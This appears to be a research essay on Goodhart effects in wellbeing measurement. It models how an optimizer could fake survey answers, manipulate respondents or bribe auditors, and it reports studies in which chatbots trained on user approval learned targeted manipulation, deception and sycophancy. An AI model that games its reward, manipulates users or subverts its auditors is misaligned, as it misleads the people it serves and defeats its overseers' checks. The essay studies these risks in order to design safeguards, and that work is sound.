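Deleting low answers raises the average with the fewest changes, because an answer of 3 is further below the average than a 10 is above it. But only someone with access to the file can delete or change answers, and that person doesn't need an AI system. Adding invented respondents is mainly useful to optimizers that can't access the records.

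Plant and colleagues attribute the same rise of 0.2 points to a doubling of income. So for a few dollars, the optimizer could in principle raise the reported average as much as if everybody's income had doubled. Under Deaton's formula, a doubling adds 0.29 points, and matching it would take 106 false answers, or $5.30.

In the example country of 50 million adults, a real rise of 0.2 points for one year would cost about $92 million, even at the cheapest charity's price per WELLBY.

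The $3.60 pays only for the AI system to fill in the questionnaires. It leaves out the cost of writing the program, obtaining the accounts and keeping them active until the panel company selects them, as well as any penalty if someone finds out. The optimizer also has to pay again for each new survey, whereas some real improvements last for years. But the panel company pays its respondents. At $1.50 per survey, 72 invented people would earn $108, a profit of about $104 before those other costs.

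The $3.60 price doesn't apply to many official wellbeing scores, because invented people can't take part in the surveys behind them. The Gallup World Poll, which supplies the data for the World Happiness Report, interviews people face to face or by phone. To change its results, an optimizer would have to influence the interviewers or respondents, or alter the data file. The low price is more realistic for a company that measures its customers' wellbeing through an online panel, or for a city that invites residents to fill in a web form.

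Where invented people can take part, the missing costs would have to be enormous to reverse the comparison. Dividing $92 million by 72 gives about $1.3 million for each false answer, and an account with a survey company costs much less than that. The price of the answers is therefore unlikely to protect a wellbeing score. Random sampling protects it better by keeping invented people out, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the data file.

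## Working on the people who answer

Random sampling keeps invented people out of a survey, but an optimizer can still work on the real people who take part. This is easiest when it knows who they are. Suppose a city hires a company to run a care home and pays it more when residents report higher life satisfaction. The company could hire more nurses. It could also raise the answers in four cheaper ways:

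1. The manager promises a better room to residents who answer 9 or 10, or hints that those who complain might lose theirs. A resident gives a higher number, but neither her days nor her opinion of them has changed.
2. Just before the interviewer arrives, staff serve cake and tell the residents how well they look. The resident feels better for an hour, and the rest of her year stays the same.
3. Staff keep telling residents that people their age don't get visitors and that other homes are much worse. She sees her family as rarely as before, but she now expects less.
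4. Staff persuade her that she never cared for company, or that her son phones every week and she forgets the calls. This may change her values or beliefs for good, but it leaves her just as alone.

The manager has to repeat a bribe before every survey, but a threat costs nothing unless someone tests it. Lowering people's expectations takes longer but may raise their ratings for years. It is also harder to judge, because a resident who expects less may really be more content.

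### A changed scale or a changed person

Medical researchers met this problem when some seriously ill patients rated their quality of life as highly as healthy people do. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz attributed such ratings to "response shift", a change in what people mean when they rate their own lives.

They described three forms of it. In recalibration, the numbers a patient uses change meaning. For example, after living through severe pain, she may stop calling a bad headache an 8 out of 10. In reprioritisation, she gives more weight to some parts of life, such as her family, and less to others, such as her career. In reconceptualisation, she changes her idea of what quality of life is, perhaps from being active to being at peace.

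Researchers look for rescaling, also called recalibration, in patients by asking them to rate their past again, as Prati and Senik did in national surveys. Suppose a woman with chronic pain rates her life at 5, then at 7 after joining a support group, but now rates her earlier life at 6. If she remembers her earlier satisfaction correctly, it has risen by only one point on a fixed scale.

The same question would help in the care home. If a resident has only recalibrated, she will also give last year a higher rating than she gave it at the time. If she has become more content, she should remember being less content. But the question can't show whether staff made her more content by improving her days or by persuading her to want less. Her satisfaction has risen in both cases, so correcting the scale isn't enough to determine whether the change was good for her.

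### Chatbots trained on approval

A care home has perhaps a hundred residents, but an optimizer that wants to influence a national survey has to reach the whole population, because respondents are chosen at random. A company whose chatbot already talks to millions of people can do this at little extra cost. In a trial of 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). If such conversations raised the life satisfaction answers of a third of the population by 0.3 points, the national average would rise by 0.1 points.

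Whether a chatbot would do this depends on its reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers reward a chatbot for its users' approval. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly.

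When all the simulated users had exploitable weaknesses, the chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, agreed with extreme political opinions, and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed.

In a more realistic version of the counselling setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave a thumbs up to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give that 2% harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. Most of the susceptible users had descriptions that made them sound gullible or dependent, but the result held without such hints. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), so a developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem.

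The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the counselling setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

The results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they decided how the simulated users would react. A thumbs up is also different from a life satisfaction report. Still, a small group can shift an average. If an optimizer raised the life satisfaction answers of 2% of adults by three points each, the national average would rise by 0.06 points,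 about as much as it would from curing the 5% of adults who were depressed in the earlier example.

A few months later, a sycophantic chatbot reached real users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. This probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

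Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway, and says it did so because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The case is better evidence than the experiment about how companies make these decisions, but weaker evidence about training, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

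### Flattery that people like

Controlled experiments show that people rate sycophantic advice highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those with the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They also felt about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that a single sycophantic conversation reduced people's willingness to make amends, based on three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

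In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern among users of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude could distort users' beliefs or make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. They found a severe risk to the user's grasp of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

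They then examined over 500,000 exchanges that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation carried a moderate or severe risk of this kind, and also when they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval fell well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words, for example by sending a former partner a message it had written. Many of these users said they regretted it. The low ratings suggest that users mark a chatbot down for harm they notice, but they can fail to notice that a belief is false.

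Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, so the high ratings may partly reflect the kind of person who has such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people prefer and then use to reward a chatbot. Using it to select replies didn't much change how often harmful ones appeared. Users' preference for flattery therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the finished system.

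These studies measure how much people like a conversation. An optimizer rewarded for life satisfaction needs them to like their lives, and flattery seems much less effective at that. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, others talked to a neutral or a challenging version, and a control group had no conversations.

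People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version, and over the three weeks they felt increasingly understood by it. But their general mood was no better than that of people using the other versions. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, although they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. In Sprangers and Schwartz's terms, the chatbot had raised people's standards, which would lower the ratings an optimizer is meant to increase.

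In a separate experiment with 500 people, 54.6% of those who tried all three versions wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. So a company rewarded for its users' choices would have a reason to offer flattery, but one rewarded for life satisfaction might avoid it.

### Do people get used to flattery?

People adapt to many real improvements, so raising wellbeing reports by improving lives takes more effort. If people also get used to flattery, corrupting respondents takes more effort too. An altered answer in a data file doesn't fade, but it counts only in that survey.

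The best evidence of adaptation comes from Kirk and colleagues. They altered a language model's internal workings to make it seem warmer or colder, and each of 2,028 people talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. If it shrank by the same proportion each time, it halved about every 13 conversations, or in less than three weeks. By comparison, newlyweds in the German panel took about two years to return to their earlier life satisfaction.

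Averaged over the month, the warm versions also improved people's mood during conversations by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit shrank too. It shrank even though the models stayed equally warm throughout, so an optimizer would have had to find something new to say rather than repeat the flattery.

After four weeks, people with warm versions did not differ from people with cold versions in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The 95% interval for the difference extended 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. If life satisfaction followed the same pattern and answers varied as much as in the Swedish lottery study, the difference would be at most about 0.1 points in either direction.

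However, people's desire for AI company outlasted their enjoyment of it. Those with warm versions became more likely to want an AI companion in the future, and 23% of all participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Other evidence also gives little reason to expect a lasting gain. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who kept using chatbots intensively tended to have slightly lower wellbeing later, although the chatbots may not have caused this. Life satisfaction fell in the French experiment with daily AI conversations.

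None of these systems targeted life satisfaction answers, so the results don't show how far an optimizer that did target them could shift them. The effect might also not need to last, because a yearly survey usually asks each person only once. If a compliment raised someone's life satisfaction by half a point for one hour, she would gain about 0.00006 WELLBYs, but if the interview fell within that hour, the optimizer would be credited with half a WELLBY.

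That requires knowing when the interview will happen, and a better mood may not be enough, since Americans' good mood at weekends hardly affected their life ratings. A compliment would also have to come very close to the life satisfaction question. Other questions in between could cancel its effect, just as one extra question cancelled most of the effect of Gallup's political questions.

Lowered expectations could last longer, because a person carries them with her. But the lasting dissatisfaction of unemployed and severely disabled people suggests that people don't always lower their expectations to fit their circumstances. Deliberately crushing people's hopes in an experiment would be unethical, so evidence on lowered expectations has to come from people who have had hard lives.

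### Hard lives and small expectations

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. A survey of their satisfaction may then make their deprivation look mild. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect less, not that they were healthier.

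Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer feels deprived, but Elster denied that this makes it fair to keep the grapes from him. He distinguished adaptive preferences, which form without the person's control, from "character planning", in which someone deliberately changes what she wants. A man who comes to despise restaurants because he can't pay for them has an adaptive preference, while one who trains himself to enjoy the simple meals he can afford is planning his character.

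Elster's distinction suggests testing people's indifference by offering them what they say they don't want. If the care home resident turns down a visit from her son when he is at the door, her indifference may be her own. The test is imperfect because someone who has gone without company for years may need time to enjoy it again.

Education can make people less satisfied with their lives. Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, models how people who develop higher standards may judge their lives more critically even as their lives get better. A girl who goes to school may want a career that her mother never considered, and be less satisfied if she doesn't get it. An optimizer rewarded only for satisfaction would then have a reason to close the school. Berggren recommends that governments also measure how people's expectations change. This would reveal lowered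 expectations, but officials would still have to decide which changes are good.

### When changing a person is an improvement

That decision depends on what makes a life go well. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) describes the usual division of theories, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. According to hedonism, wellbeing is a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. According to desire theories, it is getting what one wants. According to objective-list theories, it consists of several goods, which may include pleasure as well as knowledge, love and friendship.

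Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known test of hedonism. Neuroscientists offer to connect your brain to a machine that will give you any experiences you like. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. If they are right to refuse, wellbeing consists of more than pleasant experiences.

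People may also refuse to enter the experience machine because they dislike giving up the life they know. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine, and many chose to stay. This weakens the argument against hedonism but doesn't show that hedonism is true, since those students may have valued their familiar lives more than the pleasure in them.

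A person in the machine would sincerely rate her life at 10, and correcting for recalibration would not reveal a problem. According to a desire theory, she could still be badly off. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, points out that people can have preferences about things outside their own minds, and argues that wellbeing surveys are poor evidence of whether people's preferences are satisfied. For example, a father wants his daughter to be safe, and doesn't just want to believe that she is.

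The table applies the three kinds of theory to different ways of changing a respondent. It leaves out side effects such as the money a bribed respondent receives.

| Change | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribed or threatened answer | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Compliments before the survey | Gain for an hour | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Successful therapy for depression | Gain | Gain | Gain |
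| Antidepressants that relieve depression | Gain | Gain if she wants the relief | Gain if she can live more fully |
| Stoic training that she chose | Gain if she suffers less | Depends on the version | Depends on what she gives up |
| Pleasure-inducing drug | Gain while it works | Gain only if she wants it | More pleasure, but perhaps less of other goods |
| Contentment taught to a deprived person | Gain if she feels better | Depends on the version | Little gain, because she is still deprived |

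Therapy works on the respondent, yet nearly everyone would count a successful treatment as a real gain. A depressed woman may believe that her friends can't stand her. If a therapist helps her test this belief and she finds it false, she feels better, starts seeing her friends again and knows more about her own life. Care home staff who falsely tell a resident that her son phones every week may relieve her sadness just as well. Under hedonism, the resident's relief is a gain. Under a desire theory, her wish to hear from her son is not satisfied, and under an objective list theory, she has gained some comfort but lost knowledge.

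Antidepressants don't work by argument, but that doesn't make them a form of corruption. A patient who can sleep, work and enjoy her children again is better off according to all three theories. It's less clear whether a patient is better off if she suffers less but feels emotionally numb, as some people on these drugs do. She may have lost pleasure and some of her closeness to other people along with the pain.

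Stoic training raises the same problem without a drug. The philosopher Epictetus taught that people suffer because they want things they can't control, and he advised parents to remind themselves, as they kiss a child, that the child is mortal. A parent who follows this advice may grieve less. A critic could object that the parent has also weakened one of the attachments that make life good. If the parent chose the training because she wanted to be that kind of person, it satisfies a desire about her life as a whole, and Elster would count it as character planning.

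Desire theories give different answers depending on how they count desires. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for another dose every morning, with a free supply for life. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would improve a person's life. Parfit thought this implausible, and suggested counting only what people want for their lives as a whole. Similarly, if a user wants more and more of a companion chatbot that she enjoys less and less, a simple count of satisfied desires could still record an improvement.

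Theories of wellbeing disagree most sharply about teaching deprived people to be content. If a hungry woman learns to be cheerful, she suffers less, and a hedonist has to count that as a benefit. An objective-list theorist would reply that she is still hungry. On a simple desire theory, she is better off because fewer of her desires go unmet, but not on versions that exclude adaptive preferences.

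Some philosophers treat life satisfaction itself as wellbeing. On the simplest version of their view, a woman is better off by definition if others train her to be content with little. Wayne Sumner defended a more demanding version in 1996, which requires satisfaction to be informed and autonomous, so hers would not fully count.

Critics of Sen and Elster worry that officials could use adaptive preferences as an excuse to ignore what poor people say about their own lives. That is a real danger, and some people have good reasons to accept hardship. A dying patient who makes peace with her illness gains something valuable, partly because nobody can cure her. But a government that could feed a hungry woman and instead teaches her to be content withholds a larger benefit, even if hedonists are right that her contentment is a smaller benefit.

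### Where the theories agree

Under all of these theories, an optimizer corrupts the report if it pays or forces people to give a higher answer, or if it changes only what the numbers mean to them. Nearly all of the gain recorded after a compliment just before the survey is also corruption, because even a hedonist would count only the hour of pleasure it gave, not a better year. For these methods, we don't need to choose a theory of wellbeing before comparing the resources needed to corrupt reports with those needed to improve lives.

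Theories of wellbeing differ on pleasure drugs, comforting lies and contentment among the deprived. A hedonist might regard a safe and lasting pleasure drug as a cheap way to produce real gains in wellbeing, while an objective-list theorist might regard it as a cheap way to corrupt the report. They could agree on the drug's cost and its effect on the score, and still disagree about whether it supports the cost argument.

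Asking people for permission avoids part of this dispute. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer a mode optimized for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the system should carry out their requests, think with them or challenge them, and they could overrule its advice. If consent is the standard, a person who asks for therapy or Stoic training has agreed to the change, whereas the care home residents have not agreed to let the staff deceive them. But people can also ask for an addictive drug, and someone who has learned to expect very little may agree too easily to a programme that teaches her to be content with it.

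## How an optimizer divides its effort, and what detection changes

The manager of the care home has a fixed sum to spend next year. She can hire another nurse and improve residents' days, or she can buy treats and small bribes that raise their answers without improving their days. The city pays her by the average answer, so an extra point earns her the same money however she got it. She will probably do some of both, because the first few points are the easiest to gain either way.

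A small model shows how she would divide the money. Let *a* be the points she gains by improving lives and *m* the points she gains by corruption. The reported gain *R* and the two costs are:

R = a + m

Cost of real gains = 10a²/2

Cost of corruption = 0.5m²/2

Because the costs rise with the square of the gain, each further point costs more than the last. The next small gain costs 10*a* per point through better lives and 0.5*m* per point through corruption. The figures 10 and 0.5 are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They make a real gain cost 20 times as much as a corrupt gain of the same size. Observed prices suggest the gap is far larger for someone who can edit the data file, and perhaps smaller for someone who has to influence a hidden random sample.

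Suppose the manager has a budget of 1. She moves money from one route to the other until the next small gain costs the same on both:

10a = 0.5m, so m = 20a

Putting this into the budget gives 5a² + 0.25(20a)² = 105a² = 1. The real gain is about 0.10 points and the corrupt gain about 1.95. If she had used the whole budget to improve lives, the real gain would have been about 0.45.

She still spends about 5% of the money on improving lives because a few real improvements are very cheap. If she spent that 5% on corrupting reports too, the reported gain would fall from 2.05 to 2.

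### One budget or two

Residents lose more than three-quarters of the possible real gain here because money spent on bribes can't be spent on nurses. If the city instead gave the manager a budget of 1 for care, checked every receipt, and gave her another budget of 1 for publicity, she would spend the first on nurses and the second on corruption. Then *a* would be 0.45 and *m* would be 2. The score would be just as false, but residents would get as much care as under an honest manager.

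Most governments are somewhere in between. A health ministry can't easily spend its hospital budget on a survey, but its senior officials have limited time, and whatever they spend on presentation leaves less for hospitals. An AI system that divides the same computing time between both tasks is closer to the single budget.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the general case for employers and workers. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a reward for the first draws effort away from the second. If effort on one task doesn't affect how hard the other is, the employer can set the reward for each separately. Their main example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the test doesn't measure them. Some teachers go further and cheat, like one in Greenville, South Carolina,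 who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. Distortion is how much the effort that raises the measure differs from the effort the employer wants. Risk is how much the measure moves for reasons outside the worker's control. A larger wellbeing survey has less risk, because chance moves its average less. But a larger survey does not reduce the distortion from a question worded to draw favorable answers, so a government can have a very precise score that is also very distorted.

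*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies both theories to AI systems, and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in their case. This could help developers predict which tasks a system will neglect, but it could also help a capable system find out what its reward leaves out.

### What an expected penalty does

So far, the manager has faced no penalty for corrupting reports. Let *q* be the penalty she expects for each corrupted point, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by what she loses if caught. If an auditor catches one corrupted point in ten, *q* reaches 1 only if she loses ten points for each one caught.

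Suppose also that she has no fixed budget and spends as long as it pays. She then maximizes:

a + m − qm − 10a²/2 − 0.5m²/2

The answer is *a* = 0.1 and *m* = (1 − *q*)/0.5. With a fixed budget of 1, she spends it all and maximizes the score minus the penalty, which gives *m* = 20(1 − *q*)*a*.

| Expected penalty q | Real gain, no budget limit | Corrupt gain, no budget limit | Real gain, budget of 1 | Corrupt gain, budget of 1 |
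|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 1 or more | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

Without a budget limit, a penalty reduces corruption but doesn't improve lives, because the two never competed for money. With a fixed budget, the manager moves money from corruption to improving lives, but only slowly as the penalty rises. A penalty of half a point per false point lowers corruption by only 6%, because the manager has to spend the money on something and corruption is still cheap. Even at *q* = 0.9, two-thirds of the reported gain is false in both versions. Real gains make up most of the score only when *q* is above 0.95.

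These figures are based on the assumption that every false point carries the same risk, but a second pollster would notice a false half point much more easily than a false tenth. Suppose a false tenth is completely safe and anything above it brings a ruinous penalty. With a fixed budget, the optimizer fakes a tenth of a point, which uses a quarter of 1% of the money, and spends the rest on improving lives. The real gain is 0.45, almost as much as an honest optimizer would achieve, so an auditor who catches only large lies can do nearly as much good as a perfect one. Without a budget limit, though, the real gain is only 0.1, and half of the reported gain is false.

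A government that exaggerates by a tenth every year also becomes easier to catch. Over ten years of paired surveys, chance would rarely produce an average difference of more than about 0.05 points. The government could still blame the difference on survey method, so the auditor would have to show that the gap opened after the score began to matter.

A bonus for reaching a threshold tempts those just below it to manipulate their scores. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to a pass mark choose manipulation because it takes less effort than improvement, even though it is less certain to work. Moving the pass mark changes who manipulates, but the overall pattern depends only on how much effort each option takes and how effective it is. If a city pays a bonus to care homes that average at least 7.5, it should check most closely those that scored 7.4 last year.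 Raising the threshold to 8 would only change which homes are tempted to manipulate.

### Paying less for each point

If detection is poor, the city can also lower the reward. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner who hires a builder can see whether he finishes on time but can't measure his care or the quality of his advice. If that care is essential, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because a bonus would draw all his attention to the deadline. The result assumes that the builder will do some work willingly.

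They add in a footnote that an employer whose worker can manipulate the measure should balance the resources wasted on manipulation against the real work that the reward encourages. The small model shows how low the reward might have to be. Suppose a real point is worth 1 to the city and the city pays *b* for each reported point. There is no penalty and no budget limit, so the manager chooses *a* = *b*/10 and *m* = 2*b*. The value of the real gain minus everything she spends is:

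Net benefit = a − 10a²/2 − 0.5m²/2 = 0.1b − 1.05b²

This is highest when *b* is about 0.05, so the city should pay only a twentieth of what a real point is worth to it. When *b* is above about 0.095, the scheme wastes more than it gains. If the city paid the full value, it would get a tenth of a point of real improvement, and the manager would use resources worth 1.05 to produce it.

Even the best reward produces a real gain of only about 0.005 points, so the city would lose very little by paying a fixed fee instead. With a fixed budget, however, a lower reward doesn't change how the manager divides the money, because it reduces the value of both routes equally.

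### Measuring several things at once

Someone has to recognise a false point to penalise it. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) show in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that an evaluator who can't tell real effort from gaming can sometimes still discourage gaming by choosing what to measure.

In their example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds three points to the test and nothing to the homework, while an hour of copying answers adds three points to the homework and nothing to the test. Cheating and copying are each the fastest way to raise one mark, but matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. If the teacher balances the two marks properly, an hour of studying raises the overall grade more than an hour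 of cheating or copying.

Kleinberg and Raghavan give a general test for this. They calculate the least effort on other activities that would score as well on every measure as one unit of the desired effort. If the answer is less than one unit, no grading scheme that rewards higher marks can induce any of the desired effort. If it is exactly one unit, grading by some weighted sum of the marks will induce the agent to put all its effort into the desired activity. The agent's budget makes no difference, so giving the care home more money would not solve the problem.

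Suppose corruption is 20 times as productive as real improvement on any single measure, but the optimizer has to corrupt each measure separately. With *n* measures, it can match one unit of real improvement with *n*/20 units of corruption. To remove corruption's advantage, the city would need 20 measures that all rise when residents' lives improve, which is a lot for one nurse to handle. Different people would also have to keep the records, because someone with access to every file could change all 20 figures at once.

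In this theory, a student who finds cheating more productive stops studying altogether. The manager in the small model still puts 5% of her effort into improving lives, because the model assumes that each route gets harder the more she uses it. If every point took the same effort as the last, she would put no effort into improving lives either.

### Gains that carry over

Real gains have one advantage that the model has left out, which is that they can last until the next survey. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies agents who are assessed repeatedly and can either improve or game the assessment. Let *c⁺* be the cost of a unit of improvement and *c⁻* the cost of a unit of gaming. In a single round, the agent never improves if *c⁺* is larger than *c⁻*. Over many rounds, it never improves if:

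(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

*β* is how much the agent values the next round relative to this one, and *γ* is the share of an improvement that lasts into the next round. Both are below 1. The effective cost is lower when the agent is patient and its improvements last, because it makes the effort once and benefits repeatedly.

If improvement takes 20 times as much effort as gaming, no scheme can induce improvement unless *βγ* is at least 0.95. A gain in life satisfaction with a half-life of two years keeps about 71% of its size each year, so even for an almost perfectly patient optimizer, the effective effort is still about six times that of gaming. If the gain keeps 98% of its size each year and the optimizer values next year at 98% of this one, the ratio falls to about 0.8. An optimizer with a long horizon therefore has some reason to prevent severe disability, to which people hardly adapt, but little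 reason to provide pleasures that fade.

### When a higher score stops helping

An optimizer that spends most of its budget on corrupting reports can still do some good, and can do more if the budget grows. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes by what happens to the real goal as the measure rises.

| Outcome | Does the measure stay informative? | What happens to the real goal |
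|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Yes | It reaches its maximum |
| Benign | Less and less | It still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | It stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | It falls to its minimum |

They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, much as *R* is *a* plus *m*. They represent optimization by considering only cases where the measure exceeds some threshold, then raising the threshold. For example, a funder might survey thousands of towns and pick those with the highest scores, some of which are high because of errors.

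If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the funder still finds towns that are doing well by choosing the highest scores. When the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy and the two are uncorrelated, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal. However, differences in score among the top towns become less and less useful for judging which is better off.

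The result can be much worse if extreme errors are far more common than extreme successes. In one of their examples, the average value of the goal among the selected cases falls towards zero. For one choice of parameters, it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the threshold doubles. This is the strong form, and it depends partly on their assumption that large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Earlier researchers who assumed that errors and the goal were independent found only the weak form.

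These results describe selection among cases better than they describe deliberate fraud, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say they have not yet considered malicious players. Life satisfaction scores also can't grow without limit, because the scale stops at 10.

Whether a deliberate optimizer leaves people worse off depends largely on how much harm its corruption does. The care home manager produces 20 corrupt points for each real one. If each corrupt point also lowered residents' wellbeing by a twentieth of a point, the harm would cancel her entire real gain. If it did more harm than that, a larger budget would make residents worse off while their reported satisfaction rose. Giving residents cake before the interview is probably harmless, but threatening to move them to worse rooms could easily do that much damage.

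### Does capability favour corruption?

A more capable AI system could need less effort both to improve lives and to corrupt reports. In the model without a budget limit, halving the effort required for each route raises *a* from 0.1 to 0.2 and *m* from 2 to 4. With a fixed budget, both rise by about 41%. In either case, lives improve more and the record becomes more misleading, with still 20 false points for each real one. That ratio changes only if greater capability reduces the effort required for one route more than the other.

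Greater capability will probably help an optimizer more with corrupting reports than with improving lives. Survey answers, phone calls and data files consist of information, which AI systems handle well. Westwood's program already completed surveys for about five cents each. Improving lives often requires nurses, food or houses, which software can't supply by itself, and it may take years to learn whether a programme's benefits last. Capability could also make corruption harder to detect. In the model without a budget limit, if better concealment lowers the expected penalty from 1 to 0.9, corruption rises from zero to twice the real gain.

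On the other hand, some kinds of corruption can't get much cheaper. Cutting the price of a false answer from five cents to one cent makes almost no difference, because the main obstacles are access to the survey and the risk of exposure. Auditors can use AI too. Real improvements could fall much further in cost, and the therapy app in Mexico already costs about $6 per user, compared with $45 for group therapy in Uganda and Zambia. A cheap cure for a painful disease would help people for as long as they would otherwise have had the disease.

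No study compares how quickly the two routes are becoming easier. Over the next few years, the argument that corrupting reports takes less effort than improving lives seems stronger, especially where a survey is online or the optimizer controls the data, because medicine and public services change slowly. Over several decades, improving lives has more room to become easier. In the model, the effort it takes would have to fall twentyfold, with no change in the effort needed to corrupt reports, before the two routes took equal effort.

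### What an auditor is worth to the optimizer

Every penalty so far has depended on an honest auditor. At *q* = 1, corruption doesn't pay. If the optimizer can bribe, threaten or deceive the auditor and lower the penalty to *q*, the most it can gain from corruption is:

(1 − q)²

The optimizer therefore gains 1 if the auditor ignores corruption completely, and 0.25 if the auditor halves the penalty. Its net gain from honestly improving lives is only 0.05, so it would give up as much as 20 times that amount to control the auditor.

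If the city doubles both the reward and the penalty per point, controlling the auditor becomes worth four times as much. If a more capable system halves the cost of corruption, controlling the auditor becomes worth twice as much. An auditor who was too expensive to bribe last year may therefore be worth bribing this year, even though the auditor hasn't changed.

A second auditor helps if either auditor can impose the full penalty alone. The optimizer then has to control both, but it still gains only 1. This doesn't work if both auditors depend on the same minister for their budgets or run the same vulnerable software.

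### What each safeguard makes harder

Address-based sampling, which chooses homes at random from a list of addresses, keeps out invented respondents and makes real ones expensive to influence as long as the chosen addresses stay secret. In the example country, an optimizer that gives everyone a one-dollar treat pays $50,000 for each respondent it reaches. If a clerk leaks the chosen addresses, that cost falls to one dollar. The office can limit the damage from a leak by drawing small samples throughout the year, shortly before each round of interviews.

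An independent statistical office makes it harder to change the question or the records. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason for this separation, which is that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting the tasks that compete with it. A ministry that can't alter the survey has more reason to spend its time on services. But whoever appoints the head of the office and sets its budget can still put pressure on it, as happened to World Bank staff over their business rankings. If the office publishes its questionnaire before the survey and the anonymous answers afterwards, outsiders can check the average, and an optimizer has to deceive them too.

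Independence also doesn't make respondents honest. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, imagines a system that transfers money between regions according to how satisfied their residents say they are. Residents who want money for their region would have a reason to understate their satisfaction. Stutzer knows of no way to ask about wellbeing that makes an honest answer the most profitable one.

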